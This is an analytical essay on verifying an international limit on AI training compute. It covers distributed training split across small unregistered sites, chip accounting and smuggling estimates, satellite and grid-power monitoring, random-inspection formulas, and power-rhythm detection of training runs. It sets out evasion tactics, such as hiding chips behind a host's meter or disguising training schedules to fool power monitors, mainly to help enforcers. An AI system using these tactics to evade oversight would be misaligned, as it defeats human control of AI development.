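Here T is the longest run worth starting, and the three terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. When all three grow fast, a long run is pointless, because somebody who starts later with better equipment will overtake it. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under MIRI's agreement hardware efficiency would grow 6% a year, software efficiency 50% and investment 3%, which raises T to 740 days. So an agreement that slows progress also makes slow cheating more worthwhile. A longer run also gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to find it, but Rahman finds that even a six-month run would exceed the legal limits.

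The hardware for a covert training run would cost about $1.6 million at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million at the EU's 10^25 and $3.8 billion at California's 10^26. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 multiplies the computation by ten but the cost by more than 120, because efficiency falls sharply as the number of sites grows. About a hundred sites could match the training computation of GPT-4, while a run of 10^26 FLOP would take several thousand.

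A training run can exceed the legal limit without producing a frontier model. A small site has little memory, so it can hold only a small model, and training a small model for too long brings diminishing returns. After adjusting for this, Rahman estimates that the distributed run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model no better than a well-planned run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in one place. Rahman thinks this adjustment is too large for moderate cases, since developers often overtrain small models deliberately to make them cheaper to use.

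The paper nevertheless concludes that distributed training can beat "every existing or proposed compute threshold" and match current frontier models. This goes further than its figures, which stop at 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the bans that Miotti and Aguirre propose, and the quality adjustment leaves a considerable gap at the top. The figures are also extrapolated. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of the biggest case in the simulation, and the efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of the model training in parallel. The result for the lowest limit is much firmer, since a single unregistered cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years by the draft agreement's own arithmetic.

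MIRI has already responded by adding a second test to its proposal. The original rule counted only processing speed. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) would also require a cluster to register if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. With less memory at each unregistered site, a violator has to either train a smaller model or split one model across sites, and both waste computation. MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of evasion and requires five times as many sites. In a later paper, Rahman also finds that five times as many sites are needed, but puts the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

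The extra sites probably matter more than the money. If an enforcer has a 0.2% chance of noticing each site, its chance of noticing at least one is 18% with 100 sites and 63% with 500. Distributed training therefore hides small violations much better than large ones. But Rahman warns that an enforcer that finds a site might still be unable to prove it belongs to a training network.

Rahman recommends combining the memory limit with chip registries, whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work. The paper rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against cheating by private groups but poor against cheating by states. Its rating for chip registries is high against private groups and medium against states. Monitoring internet traffic is nearly useless against both.

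Cloud companies are better placed to notice a customer who splits a job to stay below a threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, propose a detection method based on what these companies can realistically observe and find that it catches the evasion strategies they considered. This closes off rented chips as a way to evade the threshold, but a state that owns its hardware has no cloud provider to report it.

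*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the most pessimistic view, that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It cites Mueller, who argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing and that controlling all such infrastructure in order to govern it is unrealistic at best. Mueller's conclusion seems too strong for the near future. The chips are still specialised and come from few factories, so a violator who scatters them over a thousand buildings must still obtain them first. Kryś and colleagues similarly say that export controls remain relevant.

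### High thresholds and low ones

A high compute threshold is relatively easy to police, because few sites could exceed it in a reasonable time, but it may permit dangerous work. Lowering it covers more of the danger but multiplies the places to search. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 100 therefore multiplies the number of known data centres to visit by roughly 8 to 90, not counting the hospitals and cold stores that look the same from outside.

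Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Even so, they set the registration threshold at 16 chips and say it might have to drop to 8.

The objection overlooks an advantage of a low legal limit, which is that breaking it need not be a disaster. The draft sets its ban below the level its drafters expect to be dangerous, so a covert project that reaches 2 × 10^24 FLOP breaks the agreement without threatening anyone. "Every significant project" should mean every project that could become dangerous before somebody stops it, and those are fewer and larger than the projects that are only illegal. If danger began at 10^26 FLOP, for example, the enforcer could miss many small violations and still succeed.

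The buffer between the legal limit and the dangerous level shrinks as algorithms improve. At the historical rate, a factor of 100 lasts a little over four years. An enforcer could lower the limit each year to restore the buffer, but a limit that started at 10^24 FLOP would soon cover training runs that a single workstation can manage. It would eventually cover consumer computers, and Scher and colleagues reject monitoring those because they consider it morally undesirable, even if it were feasible.

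### Slowing the fall by restricting research

In its draft, MIRI tries to avoid the dilemma by restricting the research that lowers the safe threshold. The restrictions would cover work on more efficient training methods, distributed training that evades monitoring, and better AI chips. MIRI's answer to the objection that countries would simply cheat relies on this ban as well as on tracking chips. Because the ban wouldn't stop everything, Rahman assumes that software would still improve by 50% a year. At that rate, the computing power needed for a dangerous project would take more than eleven years to fall from 10,000 H100s to 100, instead of just over four.

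Somebody would then have to verify the research ban. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms, from search warrants and lie detection to software that reviews a company's code. Verification is difficult because research needs much less hardware than training. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Barnett found that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable", and it is half the size at which even MIRI's draft would require registration.

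The need to test ideas at scale helps the ban. Ideas that work in a small experiment often fail in a large one, so a secret research group eventually needs more chips to find out which of its ideas are any good. If it tests them on a large monitored cluster, inspectors can review the training code and look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. These reviews can't catch a group that does both its research and training in secret, but they deny that group the biggest clusters.

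Verification could also concentrate on people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could advance the frontier, few enough to interview and to monitor where they work. Most would presumably obey the law, and investors would leave. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level. For the remainder, Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective tools. Scher suggests modelling whistleblower rewards on those of the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

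Known laboratories are easier to inspect. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier companies and can read their internal messages, work logs and code. States could begin this without waiting for new technology. Scher prefers automated review where possible, partly to protect trade secrets. He also warns that governments could misuse many of the 28 mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

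None of this removes the need to find hidden sites. Scher names secret data centres as the hardest problem for a research ban, just as Koopmanschap and Barten do for a limit on training. The ban is supposed to keep small sites from becoming dangerous, but much of the forbidden research can be done at a small site. For now, that research also requires human experts, who are rare and tend to talk about their work. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, it will require only the chips. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the work, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

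## How many chips could go missing

An enforcer that can't search every building can count chips instead. It adds up the AI chips that factories have made, subtracts the ones it has located, and treats the remainder as the most that anyone could be hiding. If the remainder is too small for a dangerous project, it doesn't matter where the missing chips are. This requires accounting for nearly every chip.

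*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) recommends relying mainly on tracking chips rather than on hunting for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and distributed training lets many of them train one model together. But chips pass through very few companies before reaching a customer.

### Made, minus destroyed, minus located

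The calculation itself is simple:

ceiling on hidden chips = chips made − chips verifiably destroyed − chips located

Suppose factories have made 1,000,000 chips, and inspectors have watched 20,000 go to scrap and counted 960,000 in data centres. At most 20,000 are hidden. But this is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can change it a lot. If the factory total could be wrong by 2% in either direction, the maximum could be anything from zero to 40,000.

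Factory records show how many chips were made, but outsiders have to estimate the number. Epoch AI takes the revenue that Nvidia reports from AI hardware each quarter, splits it among chip models and divides by estimated prices. Inspectors inside the factories could read the production records and check them against purchases of parts. Epoch AI also estimates the world supply of silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins a processor to its memory), and how much of each goes into AI chips. An enforcer could make the same comparison for a single company. If the company bought enough memory for 1.1 million chips but reported making 1 million, it would have to explain the difference.

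Sales records then link the chips to buyers, and the buyers declare where they installed them. Finally, inspectors visit, count the chips and put up cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately, given access to the data centres. They also describe a remote method, in which servers around the world send signals to a chip and a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server that sent the signal. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

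A state could hide working chips by reporting them as scrap. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia chip at between three and six years, so owners will retire large numbers every year, and inspectors would need to see the broken chips to verify the reports. But a hidden stock would gradually shrink as its chips wore out, unless the state could replace them.

### Few factories, and a stock that is mostly new

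New chips are much easier to count than old ones because only a few companies produce them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of companies could therefore record nearly every new chip before it could disappear.

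The existing stock of AI chips has already spread around the world, but most of it is recent. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, sales have grown so quickly that chips shipped in the past two years would provide most of the world's AI computing power even if no older chips had worn out. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide 60% of the stock's computing power, and chips less than two years old provide 84%.

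An enforcer that started recording all chip output today could thus account for five-sixths of the world's AI computing power within two years, even if it never found any older chips. But the older chips would still exist, and they could be enough for a dangerous project if it needs only 100,000 of them, even as their share of the total falls.

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would order chip companies to supply only licensed customers and would send auditors to check. They would trace existing chips through customer records, then move almost all of them into data centres that the other side can inspect. The post calls controlling the supply "easy" and finding the existing chips "only slightly harder".

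Both descriptions assume the two governments want the scheme to work. Under an imposed regime, an enforcer allied with Taiwan could still count what TSMC ships. But it would have to estimate what China's own factories make, such as Huawei's AI chips, and no inspector could count anything inside China.

### What the present records account for

No international inspectorate counts chips yet, so the best public figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates each company's share of the world's AI chips from company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports. *How to Catch a GPU* uses this data to set a rough ceiling on hidden capacity. The total covers sales up to about the end of 2025.

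| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Others, including unknown owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

The paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is different because, for example, one of Google's latest chips counts as 2.3 H100s.

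Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving roughly a million. They treat that as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips is 5% of the world's stock, enough to fill ten sites with 100,000 each. Nobody has done this tracing, so the figure is a judgement about how it would turn out.

The true limit could be higher, because we can know who bought a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the stock. It covered only large sites, so a government could do much better. But until someone counts the chips, we can't rule out that their known owners have moved or resold them.

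An American enforcer would also be mostly unconcerned about the known owners. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Auditing these five companies would account for most of the world's AI computing power, which should reassure China about the United States. But the United States would learn very little about China, where about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up.

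Missing chips are also hard to detect because chips are sold months before they start running. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and operation. The rest were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Epoch AI's ownership figures count a chip once its maker delivers it to the immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers for somebody else. A physical count of the chips in working data centres on any one day would therefore come up millions short even if none had been diverted, so a diversion of 100,000 would be hard to notice.

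### Chips that have already slipped through

American export controls provide the best evidence of how many chips smugglers can get past a government that is trying to stop them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled in.

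The estimate combines two methods, one that follows chips out of legitimate channels and one that looks at the market where they arrive.

The first method begins with the roughly 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, that court cases and press investigations allege were diverted. Two cases account for almost 90% of this total, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, so Epoch AI lowers the total to account for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to account for smuggling that nobody noticed. Drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, its central guess is that investigators find about a quarter of what smugglers divert, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. This method gives a median of 530,000.

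The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, which gives a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

The two medians are fairly close, which is encouraging. But both methods rely on investigative journalism, and some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the combined range may be too narrow.

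Other estimates are similar when converted to the same unit. An earlier ChinaTalk analysis put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's range. For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 136,000 chips were smuggled, equivalent to only 103,000 H100s because many were an older model. Epoch AI's cumulative estimate of 466,000 chips is equivalent to 663,000 H100s because it includes many newer models.

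The Megaspeed case shows how the subtraction works on a small scale. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at its sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Those chips may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not check. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were diverted. The gap justified an investigation but did not prove smuggling, even with one buyer, one chip maker and a physical count.

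Customs records allow a similar check on whole countries. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap would pay for roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case. Customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that travel through a third country, so the mismatch is suggestive at most.

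Documented transactions account for far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025. At around $30,000 a chip, the two together come to some 500 chips, or about a thousandth of Epoch AI's median count. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. It also mentions $4.6 billion of imports by Megaspeed, but that figure covers everything the company is known to have bought, so it doesn't belong in a total for smuggling.

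However, smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden. Selling them is legal inside China, so many probably run in ordinary data centres that the government could declare if it joined an agreement. A state could also hide chips made in its own factories, without smuggling any.

A count of the chips in Malaysia or Singapore would find the ones Chinese companies rent there, but it wouldn't identify who was using them. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs something like a rule requiring cloud companies to know their customers, because estimates of China's computing power vary so widely without one.

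### What China could keep back before a deal

For an agreement, it matters more how much a government could divert if it planned to cheat from the start. The AI Futures Project has estimated this for China, assuming that the United States carries out Plan A competently and that China begins a competent diversion effort one year before the deal. Under those assumptions, China could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the deal began, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% range, and the group says that it remains substantially uncertain and that many of its members had different intuitions.

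A year's head start matters a lot because, at the present rate of growth, 60% of the chips in the world on the day of the deal would have been made in the year before it.

Other figures for Plan A do not seem to fit the range. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5%. The AI Futures Project has also given a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for detection, and a figure of 500,000 has been cited too. Comparing percentages with numbers of chips requires an estimate of the world's future stock. The dates in this table assume that the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from 20 million at the end of 2025, ignoring retired chips.

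| World stock, in H100-equivalents | 0.1% of it | 0.5% of it | 1.5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 20,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 100 million (late 2027) | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| 200 million (mid-2028) | 200,000 | 1 million | 3 million |
| 300 million (start of 2029) | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 4.5 million |

If the stock is about 300 million when Plan A's deal comes in 2029, 1.5 million is 0.5% of it and 500,000 is just under 0.2%, both within the range of 0.1% to 1.4%. The 1.5% that nobody locates is slightly above that range, which makes sense because Astral Codex Ten uses it to describe a China that cheats as much as it can. On this reading, the resemblance between 1.5% and 1.5 million is a coincidence, since they would be the same quantity only if the stock were 100 million.

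Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone rather than the world's, which makes the number of missing chips about ten times smaller. If the world has 300 million chips and China owns a tenth of them, 1.5% of China's chips is 450,000, while 1.5% of the world's chips is 4.5 million. If China had hidden all 4.5 million, that would be 15% of its stock.

The top of the AI Futures Project's range is less than half of the 3% that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have already brought into China. The two numbers measure different things, but the comparison shows how much better the group expects Plan A to work than export controls have. That is plausible with inspectors in both countries and in the factories, though nobody has tried it.

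### The same share of a larger stock

Suppose an enforcer finds 98.5% of the world's chips when there are 20 million H100-equivalents. It has missed 300,000, enough for a training run at the highest proposed limit. If it waits until the stock is ten times larger and finds the same share, it misses 3 million. At the present growth rate, the stock grows tenfold in two and a half years.

Now suppose the enforcer counts the chips when there are 20 million, misses the same 300,000, and records every chip that leaves a factory afterwards. When the stock reaches 200 million, the hidden chips are still at most 300,000, or 0.15% of the total, and some of them have probably worn out. Counting early reduces the hidden stock by a factor of ten, even if inspectors are no better at finding chips.

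Whether the share or the absolute number of missing chips matters more depends on the danger. If a hidden project is dangerous only when it can outpace everyone else, its share of the world's computing power is the better measure, and waiting does less harm. If a fixed amount of computation is enough to build a dangerous system, the absolute number matters, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed.

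A fixed limit also requires more precise accounting as the stock of chips grows. To keep unaccounted-for chips below 100,000 H100-equivalents, an enforcer must account for more than 99.5% of a stock of 20 million, but more than 99.95% of a stock of 200 million. Lowering the limit to 10,000 raises the requirement for the larger stock to 99.995%. No plausible count could rule out a cluster of 16 chips, the size at which MIRI's draft agreement requires registration. Chip accounting can therefore rule out large covert projects with much less precision than it would need to rule out small ones.

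Much of the early work doesn't need a treaty. The United States and its allies could start recording the output of TSMC and the memory makers without China's consent, though they would still have to estimate what Chinese factories produce. If growth has continued at the rate Epoch AI reports, the world now adds about 10 million H100-equivalents every quarter. At a loss rate of 1.5%, each quarter of delay would leave another 150,000 to find later by searching.

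## Searching for hidden sites: power, images, people and random visits

An enforcer who knows how many chips are missing still has to find them. A hundred thousand missing chips could be in one large building, in thousands of small ones, or still in their boxes. Satellite images can reveal the buildings, electricity records can reveal the power the chips use, and informants can report what they know. Inspectors can also visit places at random, which requires a list of places where the chips could be but no sign of a violation.

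### What satellite images show

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study by the Federation of American Scientists, examines commercial images of a data centre then under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst can pick out the main halls, substations, backup generators and large cooling-tower fans. Counting the cooling equipment gives a rough estimate of how much power a site can use. Epoch AI's version of this calculation gave 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, which has a published capacity of 300 MW.

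Images are most useful during construction. On 21 April 2025 the developer at Ajman reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Pictures of an unfinished hall can also show how many rows of equipment it will hold. Once the roof is on, little visibly changes except the cars outside. An enforcer can therefore learn more about a suspect building from archived images of its construction than from a new image.

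But somebody has to suspect the building first. In Memphis, the organisers of a flight already knew where to look, and their aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at an xAI site with permits for 15. xAI began dismantling the extra turbines after public complaints. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even a very large one may look like any other industrial building. Its study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and smaller ones may occupy existing offices or factories.

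A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 measures heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which could reveal the warm air from chillers and the warm roofs of data halls, but the study leaves testing this to future research. Even a complete picture of a data centre wouldn't show who uses it, as Epoch AI acknowledges in a statement quoted by 404 Media. Baker and colleagues recommend combining images with inspections of suspect sites, though they expect both methods to work poorly for underwater data centres and for hidden ones with strong security.

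### A customer that uses 26 kilowatts

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks whether monitoring the American grid could reveal a site with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unregistered. Each chip, with its share of the server, uses about 1 kW, so the equipment draws 16 kW. Cooling adds perhaps 60%, for a total of about 26 kW. *How to Catch a GPU* assumes only 1 kW per chip for the whole site, so a small site is somewhat easier to find on Parshall's estimate.

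An average American household uses 1.2 kW, so the site would need as much electricity as about 20 homes. It would also need extra air conditioning year-round. Parshall concludes that a residential meter couldn't plausibly carry that load. This leaves about 20 million commercial meters and 1 million industrial ones. Of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings, about 943,000 use more than 25 kW on average.

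A site with its own meter would still stand out among them because it runs day and night. Analysts measure this with the load factor, which is average power use divided by peak use. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while a training site's would be close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that use at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, an enforcer would have about 7,000 to visit. This estimate is rough because the sample is mostly university and public buildings and leaves out those between 25 and 50 kW, where the smallest site would fall. A site that ran only during working hours would look more normal but would do half the computing.

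Utilities already make similar checks. To help police find possible cannabis growers, Sacramento's utility gave them lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what the 16-chip site needs.

They could also watch for the jump in power use when a site switches on. Parshall tested this with meter data from the California Institute of Technology. At night, on a line carrying about 1 MW, a 26 kW jump was seven to eight times the usual fluctuation. In the daytime, ordinary equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kW, so a single 26 kW jump was hard to pick out. This method also misses any site that was already running when monitoring began.

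A rival would therefore do better to put its chips behind the meter of a larger electricity customer, or host. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice the chips if they used less than a fifth of the host's electricity. A 16-chip site would need a host that draws at least 128 kW on average, and the United States has about 235,000 of these. A site with 2,048 chips draws 3.3 MW and has fewer than a thousand possible hosts. One with 20,000 chips draws 32 MW and has about fifty, all in heavily documented industries such as oil refining, steel and semiconductors.

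### Visiting hosts at random

Suppose electricity records can't distinguish the hosts that have hidden chips from those that don't. Inspectors can then choose hosts at random, and Parshall gives a formula for how many they must visit:

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

Here k is the number of visits, N the number of possible hosts and S the number of hidden sites. The enforcer wants a probability g of finding at least one hidden site, and d is the probability that it finds the chips when it visits a host that has them.

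The formula follows from the probability that every hidden site goes undetected. If inspectors make k visits and never visit the same host twice, each host is visited with probability k/N. A hidden site therefore goes undetected with probability 1 − dk/N, and all S go undetected with a probability of about (1 − dk/N)^S. Setting this equal to 1 − g and solving for k gives the formula.

Parshall estimates that a covert project would need 131 sites of 16 chips each to perform 10^26 FLOP in two years. Suppose the enforcer wants a 95% chance of finding at least one site (g = 0.95), and every visit to a host with a covert site detects it (d = 1). Since 0.05^(1/131) is about 0.977, inspectors must visit about 2.3% of the 235,000 hosts. That is roughly 5,300 visits in two years, or 2,650 a year. By comparison, OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

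A single site with 2,048 chips could do the same training. With only one site to find, inspectors must visit 95% of the places that could host it, but there are only about 690 of these, so 329 visits a year are enough. That is an eighth of the visits needed to find any one of 131 hidden sites, because so few places could host the single site.

The table shows how many hidden sites each project needs and how many visits per year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. The numbers of hosts for the larger sites follow from Parshall's visit counts.

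| Total training | 16-chip sites | 128-chip sites | 2,048-chip sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 sites, 24,112 visits | 2 sites, 8,239 visits | 1 site, 329 visits |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 sites, 2,649 visits | 18 sites, 1,627 visits | 1 site, 329 visits |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 sites, 267 visits | 174 sites, 181 visits | 12 sites, 77 visits |
| Possible hosts | about 235,000 | about 21,000 | about 690 |

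With many hidden sites, the two-year total is close to 3N/S, or three times the number of possible hosts per hidden site. Splitting a project therefore helps the rival only if the number of possible hosts grows faster than the number of sites. In Parshall's estimates, going from one site to 131 multiplies the possible hosts by about 340, so the enforcer needs eight times as many visits. However, the rival must then keep 131 hosts quiet.

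Random visits take far more inspections to find a small project than a large one scattered over many buildings. At 10^25 FLOP, the rival needs only 13 of the smallest sites, and inspectors must visit about a fifth of all possible hosts, or 24,000 a year. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, two sites would be enough, and the same formula requires more than 90,000 visits a year. Whether this difficulty in finding small projects is acceptable depends on how dangerous a 10^25 FLOP project is, and better algorithms will make such a project more dangerous every year.

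Even 24,000 visits might be affordable. Parshall notes that the Spanish electricity company Endesa carried out about 428,000 fraud inspections in 2024. Checking a meter is much quicker than searching a factory for servers, but Endesa's total shows that an organization can make more inspections than OSHA's 30,000.

One assumption in the table that matters more is that inspectors know the size of the hidden sites. If they don't, they have to cover every size at once, which takes about 6,700 visits a year at 10^26 FLOP and 40,000 at 10^25.

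Visits can also fail, because staff might move the chips before inspectors arrive or inspectors might mistake them for ordinary servers. If only half of the visits to the right host succeed, detecting the project with 131 sites takes 5,300 visits a year instead of 2,650. Detecting the single large site takes 1,525 instead of 329, nearly five times as many, because inspectors have to go through the whole list of hosts more than four times. Even that figure assumes that each visit's chance of success is independent of earlier visits. A site hidden well enough to escape detection on one visit would probably escape it on the next, and inspectors would never find a perfectly hidden site, however many visits they made.

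Parshall also assumes that electricity records reveal every hidden site that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. A simple test, which flagged any customer whose monthly use rose by 20% for six months, missed 17% to 26% of such sites. Adding those hosts back to the list roughly doubles the number of visits. If half of the visits also fail, the 131-site project requires around 10,600 visits a year, still well below OSHA's total.

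Parshall assumes that the chips do less precise arithmetic at about twice the speed usually assumed for an H100, which makes the enforcer's task harder. At the usual speed, the rival would need around twice as many sites, so the enforcer would need half as many visits.

The 95% chance of discovery applies to the whole two years. With 2,650 visits a year, the chance of finding at least one of the 131 sites is 77% after the first year. A rival could finish in one year by doubling its chips, but it would then have 262 sites, and the chance of discovery in that year would again be about 95%. In both cases, inspectors would find only about three sites on average, enough to prove a violation but not to stop the training.

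### Stolen electricity in British Columbia

British Columbia's provincial utility, BC Hydro, has already had to look for hidden loads of this size, at sites where cannabis growers stole electricity. By about 2011 the growers were stealing 850 gigawatt-hours a year, about 1.6% of the electricity BC Hydro sold. Parshall estimates from police files that each site's lamps needed 20 to 32 kW, which implies 3,000 to 4,800 sites. Including fans and cooling raises the load per site and lowers the number of sites to perhaps 1,200 to 1,700. In the late 2000s BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year, perhaps a tenth of the sites that were stealing.

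BC Hydro then installed smart meters and analysed their readings for signs of theft. Later it added an energy balance, which compares the power entering part of the grid with the total on the meters of the customers it supplies. If 2,000 kW flows into a line and the meters account for 1,900 kW, the other 100 kW is lost as heat or stolen. By December 2015 the utility had 9,116 measuring points, about six for each feeder, a line that supplies a neighbourhood. It could use them to find which part of the grid was losing power, and field staff then looked for the building. BC Hydro says the smart-meter programme cut theft by more than 80%.

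The 80% decline is encouraging, but it isn't a detection rate, because some growers may have closed down or started paying for their electricity. The figure also comes from BC Hydro, whose theft figures an opposition politician disputed at the time. The energy balance explains little of the early decline, because theft had been falling since 2012 and the balance came into use only in 2015. A fifth of the original theft would still be roughly 600 to 960 sites on the estimate from lighting, several times the 131 that the covert project needs.

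An energy balance also can't find anyone who pays for their electricity. If hidden chips draw power through a host's meter, they raise the supply and the metered use by the same amount, so no electricity is missing. British Columbia's experience therefore shows that a utility can catch thieves who use as much power as a small training site, but it is much weaker evidence that a utility could find a site behind a cooperative host. Only a closer look at the host or a visit would reveal that site.

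Governments searching for illicit cryptocurrency mines appear to have missed many of them. In September 2021 China's government ordered officials to look for miners in records of abnormal electricity use. Cambridge researchers later estimated that China had 22% of the world's Bitcoin computing power that month, up from almost none in August, and inferred that many miners had gone underground. Iran seized 240,000 mining machines over three years, but an official estimated that about 700,000 were still running, which would mean Iran had found about a quarter. Both governments were searching their own territory, with far more authority over the grid than any foreign inspector would have.

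### Recognising training by its rhythm

High power use can justify a visit, but it doesn't show what the machines are doing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) try to recognise training from a data centre's total power use. During training, thousands of chips alternate between computing together and exchanging results. They use more power while computing, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. When a finished model answers users' queries, power use also fluctuates, but without a steady rhythm.

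The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or parts of the network slow down, so a test for a single frequency doesn't work. Kimpson and colleagues instead borrow a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. They cut five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measure how strong each frequency is in each piece, and find the strongest rhythm that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. The system raises an alarm if this rhythm is stronger than the one found in 99% of simulated readings without a large training run.

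In simulations, metering electricity use caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When it averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%. Commercial smart meters usually record electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour, so the enforcer would have to install its own, faster meter.

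A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues reduce the rate to about 0.1% over a whole day by combining the evidence from many periods. They also tried eight ways of disguising the training schedule, and only one worked well. Its strongest version hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. Nearly all of the other 13% would probably have kept escaping the test however long it ran. In a small experiment, training with that disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

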